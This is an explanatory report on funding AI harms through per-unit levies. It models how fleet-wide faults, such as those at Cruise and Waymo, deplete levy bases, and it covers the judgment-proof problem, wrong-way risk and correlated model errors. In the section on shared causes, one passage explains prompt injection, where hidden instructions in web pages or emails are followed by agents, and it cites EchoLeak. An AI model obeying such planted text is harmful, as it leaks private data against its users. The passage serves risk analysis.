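# Paying for fleet-wide AI failures through per-unit levies

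## What a per-unit levy is and why a shared AI fault can empty it

A per-unit levy is a compulsory charge on each unit of a product or activity, such as a vehicle, a nuclear reactor or a tonne of coal. The proceeds go into a fund that pays for the losses the product or activity causes. Nuclear power, coal mining, banking and vaccination all have such levies. Levies of this kind on artificial intelligence (AI) appear to exist only as proposals, so the evidence on how they perform comes from other industries.

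A single AI fault can leave a levy-based fund with its largest bill when its income is lowest. Suppose a fund charges a company ten dollars a month for every driverless car it has in service. One night the company sends all its cars a software update that misjudges the distance to a certain kind of road barrier, and by the next evening cars in several cities have crashed in the same way. The company takes the whole fleet off the road while its engineers look for the fault, and it pays no levy while the cars are parked. Claims start to arrive within weeks and keep arriving for years as injured people learn how badly hurt they are.

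The levy base is the number of units the levy covers in a given period. A fleet is all the deployed units that run the same model or software. A levy base can include several fleets. For example, a national levy on driverless cars might cover five companies, and if one company's software had a fault, the other four would still pay. But a fleet can also span several brands. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, expect many firms to buy their AI agents (programs that plan and act towards a goal by themselves) from a handful of developers, so that "many applications may suffer from the failure of a single model". *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives the same warning. Both works base this on the structure of the market, and neither measures how often such failures occur.

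A correlated failure is harm in many units at about the same time from one shared cause. The base loss, δ, is the share of the levy base that disappears afterwards. If a levy covers 100,000 cars and 60,000 of them stop running, δ is 0.6. AI products have already been withdrawn after a single fault, though δ depends on who else was paying the levy at the time.

### The firm that cannot pay

Victims of a faulty update can sue even if no fund exists. Weil and colleagues describe four grounds on which an AI company could be liable in the United States, meaning legally required to pay for harm. The company may have been careless. It may have sold a defective product, in which case the victim need not show carelessness. It may have engaged in an activity so dangerous that it must pay however careful it was. Or it may be held responsible for an AI agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's,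 which would extend current law.

Whichever route the victim takes, a judgment is worth only what the defendant can pay. A party that cannot pay all the damages it owes is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause a $100,000 accident. He will treat it the same as a $30,000 accident, because he cannot lose more than that. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $1,000, but his expected penalty is only $300.

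Besides leaving the victim $70,000 short, the party's limited assets affect how it behaves before the accident. In Shavell's model, the efficient level of care is the amount x that minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care and L is the loss. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, a risk-neutral party with assets y below L minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. It may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The distortion is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability.

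Such a firm may also not insure itself. If the party with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne.

If lawmakers make insurance compulsory, there is money to pay for harm, but firms may still take too little care. In Shavell's model, a firm takes efficient care if the insurer can observe its precautions and price them. If the insurer cannot, a fully covered firm takes no care, since its premium is the same either way. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reports the same two outcomes, and objects that the alternative, requiring a minimum level of assets, may shut out parties who ought to take part. In an example from his earlier paper, a chemical plant with expected accident losses of $100,000 might well be worth running, yet a $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who is willing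 to pay that $100,000 but has less than $2 million.

A flat levy of ten dollars per car costs a cautious developer and a reckless one the same amount, like insurance that ignores how careful the policyholder is. If the fund also takes over the developer's liability, the scheme itself gives no reward for testing an update before release. The developer still has other reasons to test, and the largest may be the revenue it would lose if its fleet were grounded. A retention restores some of the missing incentive by making the responsible firm or its own insurer pay the first part of a loss before the fund pays anything. But it works only up to the value of the firm's assets, the same limit that creates the judgment-proof problem.

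It is hard to say how far AI companies are judgment-proof. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's insurance at roughly $300 million, based on press reports, and notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. These figures show that insurance is thin, but not that the companies are unable to pay, since Anthropic had the money. The case that companies are judgment-proof is stronger for smaller firms that build products on someone else's model, and for harms too large for any company to cover. Weil and colleagues mention damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars if an AI system that controls critical infrastructure failed.

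### Who may claim, and for what

A statute that creates a fund has to specify which losses count, what proof the fund requires and whether a person who accepts its money may still sue. In the invented case, the update would cause several kinds of loss. The crashes would injure a pedestrian and dent a van. They might also close a street, and a bakery there might lose its morning sales. Commuters who relied on the cars would have no ride to work while the fleet stayed parked.

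Existing funds differ in which harms they cover and what they require of claimants. New Zealand's accident scheme pays for personal injury but not property damage, and in exchange it bars injured people from suing for compensatory damages. The fund that the US Congress created after the September 11, 2001 attacks required claimants to give up their right to sue over them. The international fund for oil pollution from ships pays for injury, property damage and clean-up, but it caps the total and rejects claims without proof that the damage came from a ship. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) points out that many legal scholars favour "no-fault" payment for AI harms because victims of an opaque system struggle to prove carelessness. A no-fault scheme still has to establish whether an AI system caused the injury.

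These rules also affect how much the fund owes during a withdrawal. Bodily injury claims mostly stop growing once the cars stop moving, but a fund that also compensates customers for lost service owes more each day of the withdrawal, while the levy brings in nothing. Lawmakers who want to protect the fund therefore have a reason to leave lost service to contracts and ordinary business insurance.

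### Four choices inside one levy

A slogan such as "ten dollars per car" specifies what the levy counts, but not who sends in the money, when, or who lends if the fund runs short. These answers can vary independently, and each changes what a withdrawal does to the fund, though people tend to argue about them as one question.

The unit might be a vehicle, an agent, a dollar of revenue or a token (a fragment of text that a language model reads or produces, and by which providers commonly bill). An annual charge on registered vehicles still raises money during a six-week grounding, because parked cars stay registered, but a charge per mile or per token raises nothing once the service stops. Agents are hard to count because one program may start hundreds of copies for a job that lasts minutes, and a firm that pays per agent has a reason to combine many small agents into one. Revenue is easier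 to audit, though charging on it makes the levy a percentage instead of a fixed sum. A levy on revenue keeps raising money after a withdrawal only where customers have paid in advance or cannot cancel.

The remitter is whoever hands the money over, whether developer, operator, customer or insurer. It need not be the party that finally bears the cost, since a developer can raise its prices, or the party liable for the harm. In the oil scheme, the shipowner is liable, but companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil by sea in a year pay into the fund, so the fund does not lose a contributor when a shipowner goes bankrupt. If AI developers remit a levy on their own models, the firm whose fault took the vehicles off the road may also have been the largest contributor, and the fund would lose that firm's payments if the firm went bankrupt.

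A fund can collect money before any failure and hold it in reserve (advance funding), or charge contributors after a failure to pay for it (post-event assessment). A reserve is available when the fleet stops, but it takes years to build and will be nearly empty if a failure comes early. An assessment leaves the cash with the firms until it is needed, but relies on those firms still being able to pay. Financial clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and the seller in a trade, use both. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international rules for banks, defines a clearing house's default fund as the members' "funded or unfunded contributions" to an arrangement for sharing losses.

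An assessment can also be based on past activity. For claims from a large spill, the oil treaty charges contributors a fixed sum per ton of oil they received in the calendar year before the incident, so a later fall in shipments cannot reduce the tonnage charged. An AI levy could likewise charge for the units in service before the fault was discovered, and on paper that assessment would lose none of its base. But the firm with the grounded fleet would then owe money on cars that earn nothing, so its solvency would matter more than the number of cars it has.

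The last choice is who lends if the levy fund runs short. A government can provide a backstop, which is a promise to lend or pay when a fund or an insurer runs out of money. A loan gets money to victims on time but moves the shortage into later years, when levy income must both repay the debt and prepare for the next failure. If the fleet never returns to service, the loan may become a grant that nobody decided to make. Tran objects that state support is unfair because AI firms pursue commercial gain, and public money risks "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". She still treats nuclear power as a possible model, in which private insurance pays first, then a national pool, then governments, but she offers no specific design for AI. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, which does not yet exist.

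An insurance pool may pay for the same loss as a levy, but it is a different arrangement. A group of insurers or insured firms jointly covers a risk with committed capital or mutual promises to pay. Their contract sets the members' obligation, which need not vary with the number of units in service.

### Wrong-way risk

Most levies can ignore the link between losses and income. If a million cars pay into a fund and crash independently, each crash removes one of a million payers, and total claims are fairly steady from year to year. Adding cars makes claims steadier relative to income. But if the cars share a software fault, adding more of them raises the fund's income in good years and its largest possible bill by about the same proportion, and the added cars stop paying at the same time as the rest.

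Banks use the term wrong-way risk for the danger that a debtor becomes less able to pay just as its debt grows. The Basel Committee distinguishes two forms. General wrong-way risk arises when debtors' probability of default rises and falls with broad market conditions. For a levy fund, the equivalent would be a recession in which AI firms fail and use of their products drops. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the amount a particular party owes rises along with its probability of default because of the nature of the transactions with it. The invented fund faces this second form because the fleet's failure both creates the fund's debts and cuts the income it needs to pay them.

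Specialised bond insurers provide a real example from the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They had promised to pay if complex debt products defaulted. When those products lost value and rating agencies downgraded them, the insurers recorded large losses on the protection they had sold, which weakened their capital, according to the ECB's *“Monoline” financial guarantors* (2008). Few defaults had occurred by then, but expected defaults were enough to weaken the insurers. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Guaranty Insurers (Monolines)* reports that some raised new capital and kept their top ratings, while others lost those ratings and then struggled to raise capital.

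ISDA, the trade association for derivatives, explains that the insurance contracts banks had bought rose in value as the underlying products fell. But the insurer was also becoming less likely to pay, and accounting rules made the banks mark the contracts down for that risk. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported ISDA's total for these write-downs as some $54 billion since 2007, across twelve American and international banking groups.

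A levy fund is in some ways better placed than those insurers were. They had to persuade investors to put in new capital, whereas a levy is compulsory, and a legislature can raise the rate on whoever is still operating. That power helps most when the faulty fleet is a small part of the levy base. If nearly every unit runs the same model, there is almost nobody left to charge, and a higher rate on the few that remain may drive them out as well. Much then depends on how long the fleet stays out of service, because victims need the money during the months before the units return.

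## How shared AI faults spread and how much deployment they take offline

Insurers use the term accumulation for losses across many policies from a single cause. A hurricane causes such losses along one stretch of coast, but an AI fault could cause them at firms that share only their software. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings in the United States, identifies five mechanisms through which AI could produce such losses. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also contrasts AI failures with natural catastrophes. It warns, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, that flaws in widely used systems may cause losses in many sectors and countries at once, and that existing methods model this badly.

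The number of units a fault reaches limits the claims a levy fund may face, and the number that stop paying afterwards determines its income. In the few real cases, these two numbers have differed widely.

### One cause, many users

The simplest way for a fault to reach many users is through a shared model. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that only one of the hardest cases was really new: the dependence of many businesses on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. Weil and colleagues and GovAI warn about the same concentration. The study draws mostly on what insurers publish about their own products, so it is a guide to what the market will cover but doesn't measure how often models fail.

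*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how a shared failure affects the variance of losses. Suppose each customer's expected loss is *a* in an ordinary year and *b* in a year when the shared model fails, which happens with probability *q*. Apart from the shared failure, the customers' losses are independent. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches *q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*)², whereas it would approach zero without the shared failure.

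As an invented example, let a be $10, b be $1,000 and q be 1 in 100. The average expected loss is then $19.90 per customer, but the standard deviation stays near $98.50 no matter how many customers join. The formula covers only claims, not levy income.

A shared update spreads a fault in much the same way, but more suddenly, because it can break units that worked the day before. The developer can restore the previous version, perhaps within hours, but that doesn't help if the fault has been there all along. When the robotaxi company Cruise recalled its software in 2023, the production dates it gave for the faulty version went back two years.

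Firms that use different models may still depend on the same supplier. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* lists cloud infrastructure and agent frameworks (the software used to build and run agents) alongside shared models. A report summarised in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* defines systemic risk by dependence on a small number of models, vendors or infrastructure providers. A cloud outage can stop models from several developers at once, even if no developer made a mistake. A levy on use would then lose income from all of those models, though there might be few injuries to compensate.

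Attackers can also exploit a design that many products share. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system follows them when it reads the text. Leung and colleagues describe an agent as open to this when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An agent like this is vulnerable whichever company trained its model. One such flaw, EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and required no click from the victim.

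Some shared faults develop gradually. In model drift, real-world conditions diverge from a model's training data, and its performance declines without anyone noticing. Claims on a fund would then rise over months, with no obvious moment to withdraw the product. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises work by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who counts drift among the AI harms that don't require a hacker, unlike much of what cyber insurance covers.

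A fault that reaches every user may not harm them equally. Xu and colleagues point out that the same model may be harmless in a test environment, costly when it changes a live business database, and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. The number of units that share a fault therefore indicates the total loss only roughly, and a flat levy would charge all three users the same amount despite their different risks.

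None of this evidence establishes how often shared faults occur. Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on which of four databases he used, but he warns that the growth partly reflects wider adoption and changes in reporting. These counts also mix isolated errors with shared ones. RAND found that misinformation dominates the recorded incidents, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often a fleet of cars or agents will fail together.

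### Different models, the same wrong answers

A levy that covers several developers is safer than a levy on one, provided their models do not fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by measuring how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The study compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

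Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, chance agreement would be 12.7% and actual agreement was 42.3%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

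When two of Meta's models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is easy to explain because one appears to be a version of the other that can also read images. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who switched from one to the other as a precaution would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

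Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which features of a pair of models went with higher agreement. On HuggingFace, pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same underlying architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, and on Helm accuracy mattered much more than company. They estimate that two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of shared errors. That rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while being from the same company adds only about 2 points. Kim and colleagues also describe work from the same year by Goel and colleagues, which used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

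This weakens the hope that competition among leading developers will spread the risk. It is harder to say by how much, because the study measures how often two models agree only when both are wrong. A fund needs to know how often both fail. Suppose two models each err on 1% of tasks. If their errors are independent, both will fail on 1 task in 10,000, but if they err on the same tasks, both will fail on 1 in 100. A 60% agreement rate when both err is compatible with either figure.

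The chance baseline also makes the finding look stronger than it is. Some wrong exam options are more tempting than others, and a badly worded question may lead many models to the same mistake even if they are not alike in any deeper way. A wrong exam answer is also very different from a crash or a deleted database.

In a second experiment, closer to a decision with consequences, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of real résumés and job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of rejection by all 20 would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would have rejected, so the gap may not all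 be error. But even with models chosen at random, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

### Cruise: one accident and a permanent loss

A withdrawal's damage to the levy base depends on the share of units that stop, how long they stay stopped, and whether they come back. The fullest example is Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the robotaxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to NBC Bay Area. All 950 units of Cruise's driverless software had the same fault. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury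 could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The California DMV announced on October 24, 2023 that it had suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet but kept running cars with a safety driver. During the pause, a levy would have raised nothing from Cruise if it counted only driverless miles, but would have kept part of its base if it counted all test vehicles.

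By November 2 Cruise had a software fix and had installed it in the supervised cars. But the DMV had set no end date for the suspension and said it would not restore the permits until Cruise had met its requirements. One of its legal grounds was that the company had misrepresented safety information, which a software update could not fix. The driverless cars might have been back within weeks if their return had depended only on repair time.

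GM (2024) announced on December 10, 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. Five weeks later NHTSA (2025), the federal road safety regulator, closed its investigation and recorded that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its driverless software was on public roads. Cruise's pause had become permanent in less than fifteen months.

The fault doesn't fully explain GM's exit from the market. GM cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension probably made both problems worse. But a company can leave a market for reasons unrelated to any particular accident, and a levy fund still loses a contributor.

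GM, which owned about 90% of Cruise, was still solvent and expected the restructuring to reduce its spending by more than $1 billion a year. A fund that charged only the company running the cars would have lost its contributor while the owner could still pay. The fund could have collected a post-event assessment from GM only if the law creating it also bound the parent company.

The compensation bill, however, would have been small. NHTSA's review of 2,759 incident reports from Cruise found five pedestrian collisions, three of which caused injury. The whole fleet had the same fault, but it did not cause injuries fleet-wide. Cruise therefore shows how completely a levy base can disappear after one serious accident, but it is not an example of a fund facing mass claims at the same time.

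### Waymo: every car recalled, most service kept

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled almost all of its American cars in 2026 but kept carrying passengers. When a company owns its whole fleet, a recall may only require it to send new software and accept some restrictions in the meantime, rather than bring the cars into a garage.

In April an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that regulators estimated all of them had the defect. By the day of the incident, before it began the recall, Waymo had sent every affected car an interim update that tightened weather controls and changed the cars' maps. RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* (2026) adds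 that the company limited service in places prone to flash floods during heavy rain.

A company that can send an update to every car can also send a restriction, which may be why Waymo's levy base shrank so little. Cruise had the same technical ability, but Waymo could also describe the danger as a kind of road and a kind of weather, and avoid them. Cruise couldn't do this because nobody can map in advance where a pedestrian will fall in front of a car.

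The next recall came in June, after Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports 3,871 recalled vehicles and at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) says this was nearly the entire American fleet. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May while it worked on a repair, and it told ABC7 Los Angeles that service otherwise continued as normal (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

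Waymo issued another recall in November for the same kind of behaviour. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times and that there was no final fix, so they were to stay off freeways for the time being. Hale's account, written for a technology news site, is second-hand. If it is right, the fleet was barred from freeways at the end of November, more than five months after the June recall, though the cars may have been allowed back in between.

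So a fault in nearly every car led to only a partial loss of service, and the size of that loss again depends on what the levy charges for. A levy per car in service would have lost little or no revenue, while a levy per mile would have lost the revenue from freeway miles, minus the revenue from any miles driven on slower roads instead. If freeways had accounted for 10% of mileage and no trips had moved to slower roads, δ would have been 0.1. The 10% is hypothetical because the recall coverage doesn't give Waymo's mileage by road type.

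The number of recalled vehicles rose by 16% between June and November. The recalls may have covered somewhat different types of vehicle, so this is only a rough measure of fleet growth, but it doesn't suggest that the fleet shrank. When a levy is charged per car, the normal growth of a young industry can completely hide a small loss of cars from the levy base.

### CrowdStrike: a large loss and few departures

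In contrast to the Cruise case, a 2024 failure in conventional software was correlated in the full sense. On July 19, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

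CrowdStrike reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the quarter that ended in October 2024. A levy on that revenue would have kept raising money while the claims came in.

This is probably because customers had signed contracts and built the product into their systems, so leaving would have taken time and money. It probably also helped that the company identified the cause within hours and that no regulator had to approve the product's return. A business that has built its work around one AI developer's model may find it similarly hard to leave, but a robotaxi passenger can easily book another taxi through an app.

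The outage was caused by an ordinary software error, not an AI model, so it shows only that a large shared loss can occur without eliminating the levy base. The outage, the Cruise case and the three Waymo recalls are five events at three companies, far too few to estimate a typical δ. Neither robotaxi company's case combined mass claims with a full withdrawal. None of the five events exactly matches the invented driverless fleet at the start of this report.

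### Where the users go

When a faulty fleet stops operating, an industry-wide levy loses less of its base if rivals take over some of the lost use. The fraction of the base lost is δ = s × d × (1 − r), where s is the faulty fleet's share of the levy base, d is the share of that fleet that stops, and r is the share of the lost use that rivals take over. If a fleet with 40% of the base stops completely and rivals take over half of its use, δ is 0.2, meaning the levy loses 20% of its base.

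The value of r depends on the unit and on time. When one robotaxi company stops, its rivals' cars can carry some of its passengers the same evening, so a per-ride levy still collects money on those rides. A per-car levy gains nothing until the rivals put more cars on the road, which may take months. A business whose software already works with two language model developers can redirect its requests almost at once, if the second developer has spare computing capacity. A business that has tested its product with only one model will take longer.

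The DMV suspended only Cruise, so its rivals could keep operating. NBC Bay Area noted that Waymo was still running driverless cars in California and beyond. When GM gave up the robotaxi business a year later, Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reported that Waymo was expanding into more cities. By May 2026, according to RTTNews, Waymo was providing over 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities. The industry's base had survived the loss of one of its main companies. Nobody has shown how many of those riders would otherwise have used Cruise, and Waymo might have grown as fast without the suspension.

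When a company leaves and rivals take over its customers, each remaining company makes up a larger share of the levy base, so s is higher when the next fault appears. An American robotaxi levy in 2023 could have lost Cruise and still charged Waymo. In 2026, it would have relied much more heavily on Waymo, and few other companies could have taken over Waymo's passengers quickly. Switching developers may also fail to help with language models, because the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured means a customer may encounter the same error with the new developer.

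Substitution fails completely if a regulator stops the whole class of product. Then s is 1 and r is 0, and the levy base falls by the share of the class that stops. The California rules that the DMV cited refer to "the manufacturer's vehicles", so the DMV could remove Cruise without affecting its competitors. A regulator would have reason to stop the whole class if every company used the same faulty component, or if investigators could not tell which products were safe. It might also do so if an accident discredited the entire industry's safety rules, as happened with Japan's nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

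## A worked example with one million AI units

The damage a withdrawal does to a levy fund depends on how much the fund has saved and how many units it can still charge. The example below shows how these two factors interact. It uses invented round numbers and includes interest only at the end.

Suppose a million AI units are in service, each carrying a levy of $100 a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that a fleet-wide fault causes $3 billion in losses. The expected loss is 2% of $3 billion, which is $60 million a year, or $60 per unit-year (one unit in service for one year). The levy brings in $100 million a year, two-thirds more than the expected loss, so it looks ample.

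The expected loss is $60 million a year, but the fund pays nothing in most years and owes $3 billion in a bad one. Saving $3 billion takes 30 years, and the chance of at least one failure in that time is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If a failure occurs within those 30 years, the first comes after 14 years on average, when the fund holds $1.4 billion, less than half of what it owes. Saving the full amount in five years would require a levy of $600 per unit-year, ten times the expected loss per unit.

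The example also favors the levy by assuming a full fleet from the start. If the fleet grew evenly from 200,000 units in the first year to a million in the fifth, five years of levies would raise $300 million instead of $500 million, but a failure at the end of the fifth year would still cost $3 billion.

Even the $60 may be too low, depending on how the fund's actuaries calculate it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve simulated AI agents that handle customer operations. Multiplying the average chance of harm by its average severity and average reach gave an expected loss of $838 per episode. The true average in the simulation was $1,775, because an attack on the agent raises all three at once. Their inputs are illustrative too, so the ratio is not a forecast. But an error of that size would raise the $60 to about $127, and a $100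 levy would lose money on average.

### A failure after five years

Suppose the failure comes at the end of the fifth year. The fund has $500 million, owes $3 billion and is $2.5 billion short. The chance of a failure within the first five years is about 10%, so a failure this early would be unlucky but not extraordinary.

Something similar happened in California. In July 2019, the state created a wildfire fund to reimburse electric utilities for claims from fires their equipment starts. According to E&E News' *Calif. utilities launch seven-figure campaign to replenish wildfire liability fund*, the fund was to have $21 billion from utility shareholders and customers. Two fires in its first two years led to moderate claims. In January 2025, the Eaton Fire destroyed more than 9,400 buildings near Los Angeles. The California Wildfire Fund (2025) acknowledged in its annual report that claims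 from this fire alone might "fully exhaust the Fund" if Southern California Edison turned out to be liable. KESQ's *SCE's wildfire recovery program offers $700 million to over 5,000 fire victims* (2026) gives estimates of up to $45 billion for the fire's total cost.

California at least kept its levy base, because people still bought electricity. Papers from the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, show that the charge on customers' bills raised $925 million in 2025, the year of the fire. The fund budgeted only slightly less for 2026.

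Even so, refilling the fund was expensive. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed adding $18 billion, half from shareholders and half from extending the customer charge by ten years. A study that the legislature ordered looked at a more durable fund of $36 billion, which would have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. An average customer would pay $11 a month for it instead of $2.50, and another $8.50 a month if the fund needed refilling.

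In the invented case, a fund that keeps a stable base of one million units would also face a large but manageable bill. Repaying $2.5 billion over ten years, or ten million unit-years, costs $250 per unit-year. If the fund also keeps saving $100 per unit-year for the next failure, owners pay $350 per unit-year in total. They have reason to keep saving, because the chance of another failure during those ten years is about 18% if the yearly risk stays the same.

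Now let the base shrink. Suppose only 20% of the units run for the first two years, while engineers and regulators deal with the fault, and 60% run for the next eight because some customers never return. No AI product has yet followed this path, as Cruise's driverless cars never came back and Waymo's mostly kept running. For a debt D, the levy that repays it is

τ = D / (N × Σ(1 − δₜ)),

where N is the original number of units, δₜ is the base loss in year t, and the sum runs over the repayment years. Here the sum is 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 8, or 5.2, which leaves 5.2 million unit-years to charge. The levy rises to about $481, nearly five times the original rate, and the owners who pay it are the ones who kept their units in service.

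### Several suppliers

Suppose instead that the faulty units come from one supplier with a fifth of the market. The supplier has to withdraw its product, and half of its users switch to a rival. Then δ is 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.1. If the base stays at 90% for the full ten years, the fund can charge for nine million unit-years and the levy is about $278.

This calculation keeps the debt at $2.5 billion so that only the base changes. But a fault in a fifth as many units would probably do less harm. If the harm were proportional, it would be $600 million. The fund would then be only $100 million short after five years and could collect that in a little over a year at the original $100 levy.

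Competition does not make an early failure any less likely, though. If each of five equal suppliers has its own 2% yearly chance of a fault that costs $600 million, the expected loss is still $60 per unit-year. The fund needs six years to save enough for one failure. The chance that at least one supplier fails in that time is again about 45%, because five suppliers over six years have as many chances to fail as one supplier over thirty. Competition does limit the debt from a single failure to at most $600 million.

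All of this assumes that the suppliers fail independently and that customers who switch get a different model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers that two AI vendors may use the same model. If a regulator withdrew that model, the customers who had switched would have to stop using it too, and the fund would lose them a second time.

### The most a levy can raise

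So far the levy has had no effect on how many units people run. In practice some owners would stop using a unit that costs them an extra $481 a year. A simple way to include this is to let each dollar of levy drive away a fixed fraction b of the units. N is now the number of units that would run with no levy, and yearly revenue is

R = τN(1 − bτ).

A higher rate collects more from each unit but reduces the number of units. Annual revenue peaks at N/(4b), when τ is 1/(2b) and half the units have gone.

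If b is 0.0005 per dollar, every $100 of levy drives away 5% of the full base of a million units. The levy could then raise at most $500 million a year, at $1,000 per unit. If b is 0.001, the maximum falls to $250 million a year, at $500 per unit. The table gives the levy per unit-year that would repay $2.5 billion in ten years. For simplicity, the fund's first five years of savings stay at $500 million throughout.

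| Base after the failure | Unit-years before anyone leaves because of the levy | Levy if nobody leaves | Levy if b = 0.0005 | Levy if b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units keep running | 10 million | $250 | $293 | $500 |
| One supplier withdrawn, half its users switch | 9 million | $278 | $333 | No rate is enough |
| 20% for two years, then 60% for eight | 5.2 million | $481 | $804 | No rate is enough |

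A levy of $804 drives out about 40% of the units that survived the failure. It raises $2.5 billion over ten years, close to the $2.6 billion maximum that this base could yield. A levy of about $1,196 would raise the same amount from far fewer units, so raising the rate that far would shrink the industry for no extra money.

With b at 0.001, a full base can just repay the debt within ten years, and losing a tenth of the base makes that impossible. On the badly reduced base, the fund could collect at most $1.3 billion, about half of what it needs. The legislature could give the fund longer, but repayment at the peak levy of $500 would take 18 years, and the chance of another failure in that time is about 30%.

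Nobody has measured b for AI products, and it surely depends on what a unit earns. An extra $804 a year might be a minor cost for a robotaxi that carries passengers every day, but it is more than three times the yearly price of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. The fraction that leaves may also rise over time, because customers under contract cannot leave immediately. A straight line is the simplest assumption, but a levy might have little effect up to some price and then drive nearly everyone away.

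Leung and colleagues describe a similar limit for voluntary insurance against the failure of a shared model. They argue that no plausible buyer would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss. A levy is compulsory, so owners can refuse the cover only by giving up the product.

### Why a bigger fleet does not help

Doubling the fleet would raise levy income to $200 million a year, but it would also raise the fleet-wide loss to about $6 billion, so the fund would still need 30 years to save enough to cover it.

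Size does little to steady the losses either. Suppose the yearly loss from each unit has variance σ², and the correlation between any two units' losses is ρ. The variance of the average loss across N units is

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

If the losses were independent, the variance would be σ²/N. The correlated fleet is therefore only as steady as a smaller number of independent units, namely

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

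At a ρ of 0.01, a thousand units count as about 91 independent ones, and a million count as about 100. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the fleet grows.

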